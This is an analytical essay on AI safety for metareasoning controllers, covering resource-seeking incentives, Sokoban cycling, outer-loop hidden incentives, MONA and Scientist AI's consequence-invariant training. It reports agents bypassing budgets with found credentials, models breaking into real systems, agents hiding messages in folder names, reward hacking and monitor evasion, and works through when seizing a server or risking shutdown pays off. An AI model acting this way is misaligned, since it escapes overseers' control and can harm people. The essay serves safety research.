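Callaway and colleagues' metareasoner estimates the value of every available computation and runs the one with the highest estimate, so it is an optimizer. A halting unit that learned to make equally good choices without comparing estimates is not. Oddly, the definition may therefore exclude a controller only because it reaches its choices by a less transparent method. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to give a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

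Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* responds to this definition. Demski uses the term "selection" for the kind of search the definition describes. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts. Powerful controllers often contain a search, as chess programs do, but Demski thinks systems become agent-like before that stage. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant also senses and corrects, in far more complicated ways, without representing its target anywhere. A guided missile may use a model and a formula without searching.

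Metareasoning combines search and control. In Demski's account, a good search algorithm has to choose what to evaluate next, and this choice is control because every evaluation uses processing power that the algorithm can't get back. This inner controller aims to find the target quickly. If evaluations used no resources, the algorithm could check everything and would need no controller. The result depends more on control as each evaluation uses more resources.

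By this account, a confidence threshold resembles a thermostat, since it monitors the network's confidence and triggers another pass when confidence is too low. A halting unit is closer to a plant, since it may not represent any target. Horvitz and Breese's formula for stopping is like the guided missile. A comment on Demski's post adds that a system always searches within its model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the search may not optimize anything outside the model.

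### Three controllers

The table applies these definitions to a fixed threshold, a halting unit trained by ordinary gradients, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose its reasoning steps and call tools such as web search and email.

| Definition | Fixed confidence threshold | Learned halting unit | Reward-trained controller with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pillars (Bengio and colleagues) | No | No, since it can only stop or continue | Yes, to some degree |
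| Adapts if its actions have different effects, with frozen weights (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | Only if it adapts when told |
| The same, including the process that made it | Yes, through the engineer | Yes, through training | Yes, through training |
| MEG towards accuracy minus computation (MacDermott and colleagues) | From zero to the maximum, depending on the queries | Above zero if the goal helps predict when it stops | Potentially much higher |
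| MEG towards the lawn | Zero if nobody acts on the answers | Zero if nobody acts on the answers | Above zero if it uses tools to steer the lawn |
| Internal search on an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Selection or control (Demski) | Control | Control | Control, perhaps with selection inside |

The definitions disagree most about the two simpler controllers, partly because they differ on whether training is part of the system. This matters for a frozen halting unit, which was adapted during training but no longer changes. The definitions also differ on whether agency depends on behaviour or mechanism, and a threshold can behave exactly like an optimal controller without searching for anything.

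Experiments could test the uncertain entries for the language model. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when someone tells them that their actions will have different effects. A model with frozen weights could meet this criterion by adapting to a change described in its prompt. Fan and colleagues came close to testing this with their shared-budget exams, where the stated point values had little effect on how the models allocated their tokens. Models trained to keep to a stated length do respond to the prompt, but only to what it says about length.

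Unlike the others, the controller in the last column has tools, and it was also trained differently. If an engineer let a halting unit send a web search instead of running another pass, it could affect things outside the machine, even with the same training method. Without tools, a reward-trained controller can influence the world only through its answer. For example, the networks that learned which Sokoban moves to simulate had no effect outside the program until they made a move. Tools therefore account for most of the difference in what a controller can steer, while reinforcement learning mainly lets it choose among more options.

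The Explainer has no tools, but it can choose from about eight trillion sets of five statements, so its MEG towards accuracy could reach nearly 30 for a single choice, compared with 0.69 for a halting unit. It might also learn to search internally for useful statements. Its MEG towards the lawn would be zero if nobody acted on its answers, but people consult a predictor in order to act on its answers, so that guarantee doesn't hold in practice. The test of adaptation is still whether training would produce a different Explainer if its answers had different effects on the world. Consequence-invariant training requires that it would not produce a different Predictor, and the Explainer would need to meet the same condition.

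## Would a controller try to get more computation than it is given?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gives the main reason to expect a controller to seek more computation. In Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to get more resources if they would help it play better. The machine would pursue hardware only as a means to playing better, which makes getting hardware an instrumental goal. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he adds that if others hold the resources, such systems will have a motive to obtain them by trade, manipulation or theft.

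Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a few instrumental goals, including getting more resources and thinking better, would serve almost any final goal. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The machine can't change the digits, so its target is as fixed as the posterior in the Scientist AI design. But more hardware would let it calculate more digits, so in many situations it would have a reason to acquire hardware without limit.

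Bostrom allows that an agent may prefer to stay less intelligent if improving takes too much time and effort, and that an agent with no easy way of getting resources may do best not to try. Critics of the argument go further and doubt that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be more likely than not to seek resources. Their objection has little force here because it concerns random desires, whereas a metareasoning controller's objective is accuracy minus a penalty for computation. That total improves when each unit of computation carries a smaller penalty.

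For a controller, the argument needs four conditions:

- The controller has an action that changes how much computation it receives, or how large a penalty it pays.
- It has a model of how that action leads to better results, or training has rewarded the action often enough for the controller to repeat it without a model.
- Its objective counts results that come after the extra computation arrives.
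- The expected gain is larger than the cost of the action, measured by the same objective.

A halting unit can get more computation only by running another pass, and each extra pass incurs the penalty. A controller that can run code on a machine with a network connection may have other ways to get more.

### What free computation is worth

The best policy for the worked query has an expected total loss of 0.2024. If checks carried no penalty, the system could run them until it was almost certain, and the expected loss would approach zero. Removing the penalty would therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.2024, which is about the penalty for four checks. If the controller considered only this query, trying to get computation without a penalty would increase its total loss if the attempt took more effort than about four checks.

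The gain grows with the number of queries the objective counts. Suppose that getting access to free hardware takes as much effort as 20,000 checks, or 1,000 units on the Brier scale. The attempt would not be worthwhile for one query, but it would break even after about 4,900 similar queries and gain about 201,000 units over a million. The hardware and the controller's abilities are the same in all three cases, and only the number of queries counted differs. If the attempt had a 1% chance of success, it would break even after about 494,000 queries.

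### Why a small gain can justify drastic means

A controller with at most 0.2024 to gain might still do something drastic, because a system that maximizes expected utility takes the best available option even if it is only slightly better than the others. Bostrom illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

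The system in the worked query also keeps checking if checks carry no penalty. At a lead of ten, the remaining expected loss is about one in a million, and another check would still reduce it. The system normally stops at a lead of two only because of the penalty, so it matters what the penalty covers.

The size of the gain also limits only how much the controller would give up, as measured by its own objective. Suppose it could take over a hospital's server with a command that took as much effort as one check. It would gain up to 0.15, and harm to patients wouldn't reduce that gain because the objective doesn't include patients.

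A threat to stop the system is a weak deterrent for a similar reason. If engineers caught the attempt and ended the query immediately, the system would have to answer 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. That is only 0.048 worse than its expected result from following the rules, whereas success would improve the result by 0.2024. The attempt would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above about 19%. Both the possible gain and the possible loss are small when the objective covers a single query.

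### A network that walks in circles

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a small network (1.29 million parameters) that learned to get more computation by acting on its environment. It plays levels with four boxes, runs its layers three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next. Every move therefore gives it more computation, even if the move achieves nothing in the puzzle.

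The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each move and adds 10 for finishing a level. Stepping away from a square and back therefore reduces the reward by 0.2. If we count only the bonus for finishing, this detour is worthwhile if the extra computation raises the chance of solving the level by roughly two percentage points.

The trained network does make such detours, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box. The researchers counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five moves, when a single bad push can still make the level unsolvable.

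To test whether the cycles served a purpose or the network was simply lost, the researchers used a probe to read its planned box movements from its internal state. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match with what the network later did, plans scored 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the same point in other games. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at other times. So the network tends to walk in circles when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during the cycles.

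Forced pauses for thinking, which Arthur Guez and colleagues had found helpful in the original 2019 design, also reduced the cycles. Pausing for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. Pausing for more than 16 steps slightly reduced the benefit.

In another test, the researchers waited until the network was about to start a cycle and gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more, as long as a typical solution.

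Finally, they trained new versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the networks stood still more and walked in circles less. The total time spent on both stayed about the same or fell slightly, even when the penalty for standing still was half the penalty for a move. The networks therefore switched to the less penalized way of getting computation, but they didn't use more computation overall.

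Together, these tests are strong evidence that most of the cycles are a way to gain thinking time, though the researchers think a few are accidental. The network may not represent computation as something it can obtain. The researchers looked for signs that it compares plans by their value and found none. Trial and error would have been enough to teach the network to cycle, because games in which it delayed a risky push tended to end better. This is why the second condition above doesn't require a model.

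The network stays within the rules of the game, and its cycles are harmless because walking moves no boxes. Training taught it to avoid ruining the level, which would lower the reward, but not to avoid harm in general.

### Language-model agents and their limits

A language-model agent can often reach the settings that control its own resources. *RSIGym (2026)* documents a case in an environment where agents do AI research on a fixed budget. Shortly after one run began, the agent, Claude Opus 5, listed the settings of its sandbox and found the credentials for its own model. The researchers billed use of that model separately from the budget.

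The agent then wrote scripts that used the credentials to send requests to about 14 models and checked its remaining balance before and after each request. The balance didn't change, which confirmed that the requests bypassed the budget. They also bypassed a restriction that allowed only Opus 5 as a teacher model. A separate AI agent monitoring the run reported the scripts, and the researchers stopped the run. By then the agent had made 15 successful requests, using about 102,000 tokens worth $0.06.

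The credentials gave the agent a way to reach more computation, and its scripts tested the link directly. The requests didn't count against its budget, and the run was long enough for extra models to be useful. But the researchers stopped the run before the agent submitted any work, so the agent's purpose is unclear. It may have been looking for better teachers rather than more computation, or exploring what the environment allowed.

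More evidence that agents use drastic means for limited tasks comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The models were trying to complete a test, not to gain computing power.

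Agents also often leave computation unused. In *OWE-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the two Claude models tended to stop before their time ran out. The researchers varied the time limit stated to Claude Opus 5.5. It stopped sooner when told that the limit was four hours, often after about an hour when designing an aircraft. No run reached its limit, so the number in the prompt must have caused the difference.

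Stopping early can lower the score. At time limits of up to one eighth of the normal length, OpenAI's Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points, and *OWE-Bench* attributes this lead to Astra working until the limit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need (2026)* reports a similar pattern in agents that build machine-learning systems. Single attempts improved as the time limit rose, but agents told to use as much of a 12-hour limit as possible used far less than that on average.

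An agent that sought as much computation as possible would presumably first use all the time it already had. Some agents stopped early, so these results are evidence against a general drive for computation in current models. They are weaker evidence about what an agent does when a limit blocks its task, because the agents that stopped early had not reached a limit.

### Does scarcity penalize hidden plans?

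Bengio and colleagues argue that a shortage of computation makes the 2025 version of Scientist AI safer because a hidden agenda, such as a long-term plan to take control, is less likely to develop in its inference network. The network never has as much computation as it could use, so working on such a plan would make its predictions less precise elsewhere. Training favours precise predictions and should therefore select against the plan.

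They compare this with how scientists choose theories. The equations of quantum physics are more general than the approximations of chemistry, but they take too much computation to apply directly to a large molecule. A system with limited computation would therefore rely on chemistry. It should likewise avoid a theory that requires extra inference without explaining the data any better. A theory containing a hidden agent is also longer, and every ten extra bits of description divide its prior probability by 1,024.

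The worked query shows roughly how large the penalty for hidden planning would be. Suppose the system has a fixed budget of checks, and a hidden plan uses as much computation as one check.

| Budget in checks | Expected loss without a plan | Expected loss with a plan | Penalty for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0126 | 0.0162 | 0.0036 |
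| 20 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |

Increasing the budget from one check to 20 makes the penalty more than 300 times smaller. The penalty never reaches zero, but random variation in training could easily outweigh a difference of 0.0003. The protection therefore weakens as the budget grows, and Bengio and colleagues intend their system to keep improving with more computation.

Extra computation may remain useful for much longer on harder questions, and a general predictor will always face some of these. But a network that runs the same layers for every query has computation to spare on the easy ones. A good stopping rule would remove most of this spare computation by ending easy queries early. A penalty for each computation is also a more reliable constraint than a fixed budget. At 0.05 per check, a plan that takes as much computation as one check always adds 0.05 to the loss, unless engineers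 reduce the penalty as hardware gets cheaper.

A plan that the network learns in training can avoid most of the penalty. The best program for the worked query only needs to store its stopping point. Similarly, a network could store a rule that serves a plan, such as understating the risk of any request for more hardware, and would not have to work out the plan again for each query. Bengio and colleagues include the size of the network among its scarce resources, so a stored rule would use some capacity, but in a network with billions of weights the resulting loss of accuracy might be too small to measure. The 1,024-fold reduction also does little to prevent such a plan, because it applies to theories in the world model and not to the weights of the inference network.

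Something would still have to put the rule there, and training on a fixed dataset doesn't reward it. So the main protection against stored plans is that training doesn't reward them, and the scarcity of computation adds little.

Scarcity can even encourage a system to plan to get more computation. Bengio and colleagues' argument applies to computation that doesn't improve predictions, but getting more computation does improve them. In the worked query, free computation is worth 0.064 when the penalty per check is 0.01, and 0.202 when it is 0.05. At 0.10, the penalty rules out even one check, and free computation is worth the full 0.25. The Sokoban network fits this pattern. It walked in circles when it was short of thinking time and mostly stopped when the researchers gave it more.

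Bengio and colleagues, discussing the 2026 design, acknowledge the worry that any capable system with a persistent goal would tend to seek resources, even if the goal is accurate prediction. Their main answer is consequence-invariant training, which would not reward answers for bringing in more resources.

A dangerous Predictor could still arise by accident, so Bengio and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of this. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the most that training could increase such a share. If the largest share were one in a billion and training could increase it at most 1,000-fold, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect the share to be tiny because a Predictor would have to understate risks consistently across many queries to cause serious harm. They argue that both factors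 are small but have not measured them.

The limit covers harm that comes through the Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a tool-using version to later work, but they give conditions for tool use. A tool must reduce the error on the current query, and its results may enter the Predictor only as information to condition on. Its use must not train the Predictor to steer the world. A rented server of any size could meet these conditions by running a longer simulation and returning the result. The scaffold would therefore need a separate limit on how much hardware a query can use, and the controller must not be able to change that limit.

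## Can the controller's objective be confined to the current query?

A controller has far more to gain from free computation if its objective covers many queries instead of one, so engineers have a strong reason to want a per-query objective. Such an objective is easy to write down, since it counts only the error and the computation for the current answer. It is harder to make sure that training, and everything developers do around it, rewards only what the objective counts.

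### What a sum over queries rewards

An invented example shows how a wider objective can go wrong. Suppose a system answers a gardener's questions and is trained to minimize its total loss over the whole stream, so a question that is never asked adds nothing. The gardener asks whether some new grass seed will survive the winter, and the system's belief that it will is 0.50. A confident answer would satisfy the gardener. An uncertain answer would lead to a follow-up query as hard as the worked example, with an expected total loss of 0.2024 under the best policy.

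Reporting 0.50 + *d* instead of 0.50 raises the expected Brier loss by *d*². The distortion lowers the total if *d*² is less than 0.2024, or *d* is less than about 0.45, so the system could report almost 0.95 and still do better than by being honest. If a confident answer averted two such queries, even reporting complete certainty would lower the total.

Raising the report can help the system even if it only makes the follow-up query less likely. Suppose that raising the report by *d* reduces the chance of a follow-up by *d*. The net gain is then 0.2024*d* − *d*², which is largest when *d* is about 0.10. Squared error is almost flat near its minimum, so moving the report by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the loss. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report for a single answer is the system's belief, but even a slight benefit from influencing later queries can move the best report away from that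 belief.

Changing how the loss is scored doesn't solve the problem. Suppose training rewards the improvement over a guess of 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25. Each hard query then adds 0.25 − 0.2024 = 0.0476 to the reward, so the system gains by being asked more questions and could shift a report by up to 0.22 to provoke one. To remove the incentives both to provoke and to avoid follow-ups, engineers would have to compare each query's loss with its own expected loss, which they don't know in advance. A per-query objective ignores the follow-up, so the best shift, *d*, is zero.

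### Four boundaries

A distorted answer benefits the system only if it changes something in the world, which changes a later query or outcome, which changes a loss, which changes the network's weights. Engineers can break this chain of events in several places.

| Boundary | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between queries | Plans that need a record of earlier answers | Habits stored in the weights, and records kept outside the system |
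| Reward counted per query | Giving a worse answer now to make later queries easier | Choosing between versions by their results over many queries |
| No gradient from later effects | Learning from the real or simulated consequences of an answer | Selection that doesn't use gradients |
| Training on fixed data | Changing the outcomes that determine the score | Rewards for predicted effects, and influence on the next dataset |

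Taking away a system's memory restricts what it can do during use, but doesn't change what training favours. Such a system could still have learned to answer 0.95 to every question about grass seed, without needing to remember its earlier answers.

Fixed data and blocked gradients are also easy to confuse. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) warns against training a predictor to reduce its errors after release, because this would reward biased predictions that persuaded engineers to give it more computing power. He argues that cutting off real interaction during training isn't enough, because the system could model the effects of its predictions and learn from the benefits it anticipates. The 2026 Scientist AI design trains the Predictor on questions about what would happen if the system released a certain answer, but Bengio and colleagues require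 that no training signal pass back through the released answer into the Predictor.

### When an outer loop looks further ahead

Engineers often add an outer loop to ordinary training to tune its settings or choose between several networks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this loop can respond to incentives that the inner training does not. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve performance but the learning algorithm doesn't learn it. Changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive even if the loss stays the same.

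In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but loses 1 in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The training counted only the current reward, so the agent was supposed to defect, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it nearly always did.

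Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward for each move had not changed, but agents that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

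In a second test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would have no randomness at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now in return for a perfectly predictable number later. Learners rarely made this trade under ordinary training, but often did when population-based training selected among many of them.

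Cooperation sometimes emerged without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time because its current move was usually the same as its previous one. After a period of cooperation, the first defection earns 0.5, but each further one loses 0.5. The estimated value of defecting therefore falls until cooperation looks better again. The agent had no memory of its moves and its reward covered only one step, but because its moves determined its training data, it still learned the behaviour those limits should have prevented.

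Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifices benefited a different one. Rotation brought cooperation close to its normal level in most settings, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the system accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more. The method also requires several copies of the environment, whereas a released predictor affects only one world.

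Fixed data would have prevented the failures in both tests. For a metareasoning controller, the danger comes from tuning during live use. If engineers choose the penalty for computation by comparing losses on real queries from week to week, they are running an outer loop. This loop is weaker than population-based training, which copies successful networks' weights as well as their settings, but it also favours controllers that influence later queries.

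### Training each step on its own reward

An agent that must complete long tasks can't ignore the future. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tries to separate useful foresight from the incentive to manipulate later rewards. Training counts only the reward for the current step, but this reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent therefore learns to plan ahead only in ways the overseer can predict will help.

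Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, including the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them.

They tested this on a language model that reviewed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than any honest method could, and almost never triggered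 a monitor for mentions of nationality. With MONA, it got roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When trained with MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

The clearest figures come from a small grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can get credit for two by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the MONA team's released data, that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

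These results relied on a perfect overseer. Heath also ran new tests with overseers that had to learn which behaviour to approve. In the best of these, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely do the task hasn't had much chance to learn to cheat at it.

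Approval must not depend on what actually happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. They also stress that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so engineers should keep each step too small to do serious harm.

The natural unit for a predictor's objective is one query. A per-query objective still lets the controller plan across all the computation within that query. This is harmless for a halting network that can run eight passes, but a query that runs for a week with web access allows far more planning.

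### Consequence-invariant training

The Scientist AI design combines all four boundaries and adds a broader rule. Bengio and colleagues require that the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions never reward a Predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. Because the rule covers the choice between saved versions, it excludes an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested, at least within one training run.

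Formally, training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor the same way as its counterpart under a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. One example is swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. A loss that favoured Predictors for bringing about heads would violate this requirement. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior satisfies it.

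A random walk illustrates the idea. At each step, a marker moves one place left or right along a number line. A Predictor first publishes a probability *q* that the marker will move right, and if *q* is between 0.25 and 0.75, the marker moves right with exactly that probability. Every forecast in this range is self-fulfilling, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. The Predictor could publish 0.75 whenever the marker was left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and would pull the marker toward +10.

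Swapping left and right rules this out. If a consequence-invariant Predictor publishes *q* at some position, it must publish 1 − *q* at the mirror-image position. The steering Predictor publishes 0.75 at both −5 and +5, so it breaks this symmetry. But a Predictor that pulled the marker towards zero would publish 0.75 at −5 and 0.25 at +5, which the symmetry allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse. A future in which the system receives a larger server has no obvious mirror image, so the broader rule against rewarding effects may matter more here than the symmetry.

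The requirement also applies to the training process, not to each Predictor it produces. A partly trained network makes asymmetric errors, so it will almost certainly not be invariant. The random walk shows what a perfectly invariant Predictor couldn't do, but conclusions about real Predictors need a further argument.

### What the safety bound assumes

That argument is the upper limit from the previous section:

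probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss among randomly initialized networks, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after the scaffold filters them, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing.

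The proof is short. At every level of loss, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all levels can't be higher. The proof doesn't determine how large *C* and *R* are, which is the difficult question.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, if training can multiply the share only by a finite amount |
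| *C* is small | Assumed, because training has no signal that points towards the harm |
| *R* is small | Assumed, because the harm would require many coordinated errors |
| A real training process has the required symmetry | A design requirement, hard to test from the system's behaviour |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the same filter | Assumed, or checked separately for each harm |

To show why *R* might be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. Serious harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

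But the estimate depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, and errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one network in a thousand underrated every risk of this kind, *R* would be at least about one in a thousand, no matter how many judgments the harm required. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors barely affected the training loss. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of *R* by finding many dangerous networks at the same loss, but finding none wouldn't establish that *R* is small.

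Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that doesn't depend on *C* or *R*. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the same filter, the Predictor becomes safe too. But this argument doesn't cover networks that stop training early, as all real ones do.

### Does the argument cover a reward-trained Explainer?

In this argument, the Predictor's answer can include an average over the statements the Explainer proposes, so a bad choice of statements could make the combined system count as dangerous. But Bengio and colleagues don't specify the objective used to train the Explainer.

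Their rule prohibits only rewards for the effects of released answers, so it would allow some forms of reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers reward the Explainer for reducing the error on records in the fixed dataset and subtract a fixed penalty for each statement. This reward seems compatible with the rule because it depends only on the current query and on data that the Explainer can't change.

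The way engineers measure computation could keep the controller's objective from being confined to the current query. If they penalize each second used on a shared server, the reward also depends on what else the server is doing. An Explainer that could run code might then learn to slow down or stop other programs. A fixed penalty per statement avoids this problem.

How the Explainer is initialized also matters. *R* describes randomly initialized networks, and Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model. Engineers would be tempted to start the Explainer from one, because the Explainer has to write useful statements from the beginning. A pretrained model has already learned to imitate people, including how they pursue goals, so an estimate of *R* for random networks would not apply to it. The rule against rewarding consequences can still extend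 to the Explainer, but extending the numerical bound would require new estimates of both factors.

Tools need a separate rule. Bengio and colleagues state that any learned component that chooses tool calls should be judged by whether it improves the Predictor's training objective, not by whether it achieves effects in the world. Suppose the query is whether a bank will fail, and the component can search a database or email the bank's manager. An email that saved the bank might make a forecast of "no failure" come true, but the component would get no credit for it under this rule unless the reply also helped the Predictor get closer to the posterior.

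The rule alone leaves a gap, because the training objective averages the error over many queries, and faster hardware could reduce the error on all of them. Renting a permanent server could therefore count as a success for a component rewarded for improving that average. Engineers also have to require each tool to reduce the error on the current query, but they can only estimate that reduction because nobody knows the exact posterior.

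### Notes left in the world

A system with no memory between queries might still pass information to itself through the world. Its answers influence what people write, and some of that writing may enter the next version's training data. The next version could then respond to signals from the earlier one.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a similar case involving OpenAI agents with tools, which were supposed to work independently in separate cybersecurity tests. The agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents began writing messages in folder names instead. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Running them in separate sessions did not isolate them because they could all write to the same storage.

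A Predictor that returns only a probability has a much narrower channel. If it rounds each probability to ten binary digits, each answer carries at most ten bits. Thousands of answers together could still carry a substantial message, especially if people publish them.

The fixed dataset removes any incentive to send such messages within a training run, but the channel still exists. If developers keep the designs that performed best in use from one run to the next, their choices form an outer loop over successive versions. They would usually copy only the design, which passes on much less information than copying the weights, so the loop would be considerably stronger if each new version started from the old weights. To remove this loop, developers would have to compare designs on fixed data too.

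### One budget for many queries

Queries can also affect one another simply because they share hardware. Suppose two queries like the worked example share six checks, which the system divides between them in advance. The expected Brier loss for one query depends on how many checks it receives:

| Checks | Expected loss | Gain from the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.042 |
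| 3 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.011 |

Total loss is lowest, at 0.169, when each query gets three checks. Giving one query two checks and the other four raises it to 0.182, because the fourth check on one query reduces loss by less than the third check on the other would have.

Applying the same penalty per check to both queries gives the same result. With a penalty of 0.025, each query uses exactly three checks, because the third gains more than that and the fourth gains less. Any penalty between 0.021 and 0.033 would work. This is the penalty *c* from the metalevel decision process, but it now reflects how much the other query could gain from the same computation. The multiplier in *LACONIC*, which rises when a model's average response is over budget, is a penalty of this kind.

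A shared budget doesn't require an objective that covers all the queries. If every controller uses the same price for computation, each can consider only its own query and the system still divides the budget well. This method can fail if returns don't diminish steadily. In the newspaper company's problem, no single price per hour would have produced the best five-hour plan. Any price high enough to stop the third city from taking six hours would also have stopped at least one of the other two from using its share.

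A shared budget can also restore the incentive to avert queries. If one of the two queries disappeared, the other could use all six checks, and its loss would fall from 0.085 to 0.037. That gain of 0.048 would justify shifting an earlier report by up to 0.22 to avert a query, even if the objective still counted the missing query's usual loss. A controller could learn to do this if its reward covered the total over a batch or included the lower prices that follow when demand falls. To keep the objective per-query, engineers have to set the price before a query arrives and exclude later price changes from that query's reward.

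## Does tying the budget to stated uncertainty reward misreporting?

With a fixed penalty per check, the controller decides how many checks each query gets. Engineers could instead give more computation to queries on which the system reports more doubt, since uncertain answers usually have more room to improve. But the reported probability would then set the system's budget as well as answer the user's question, and a proper scoring rule guarantees honest reports only if they affect nothing except the score.

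### How far the report moves

Suppose the system believes with probability *p* that the answer is yes, and reports *r*. Under the Brier score, a report that differs from the belief adds (*r* − *p*)² to the expected loss. Let *V*(*r*) be the value to the system, on the same scale, of the budget it gets by reporting *r*. Training then favours the report that maximizes

*V*(*r*) − (*r* − *p*)².

At the maximum the slope of this expression is zero, so

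*r* = *p* + *V*′(*r*)/2.

The best report is the belief plus half the slope of *V*. In the gardener example, the slope was 0.2024, so the report moved by about 0.10.

Now suppose engineers grant extra computation for doubt, with

*V*(*r*) = 0.1(1 − 2|*r* − 0.5|).

A system that reports 0.5 receives a budget worth 0.1, and a report of 0 or 1 brings nothing. Above 0.5, the budget's value falls by 0.02 for each 0.1 increase in the report, so a system with a belief of 0.9 does best by reporting 0.8. This raises the value of its budget from 0.02 to 0.04, while its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.01.

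If engineers penalize doubt at the same rate, the slope is +0.2 and the same system does best by reporting a confidence of 1.0. Such a penalty could arise if every uncertain answer triggered a second round of checking that counted against the system.

| Belief | Best report if doubt earns computation | Best report if doubt carries a charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 or 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
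| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

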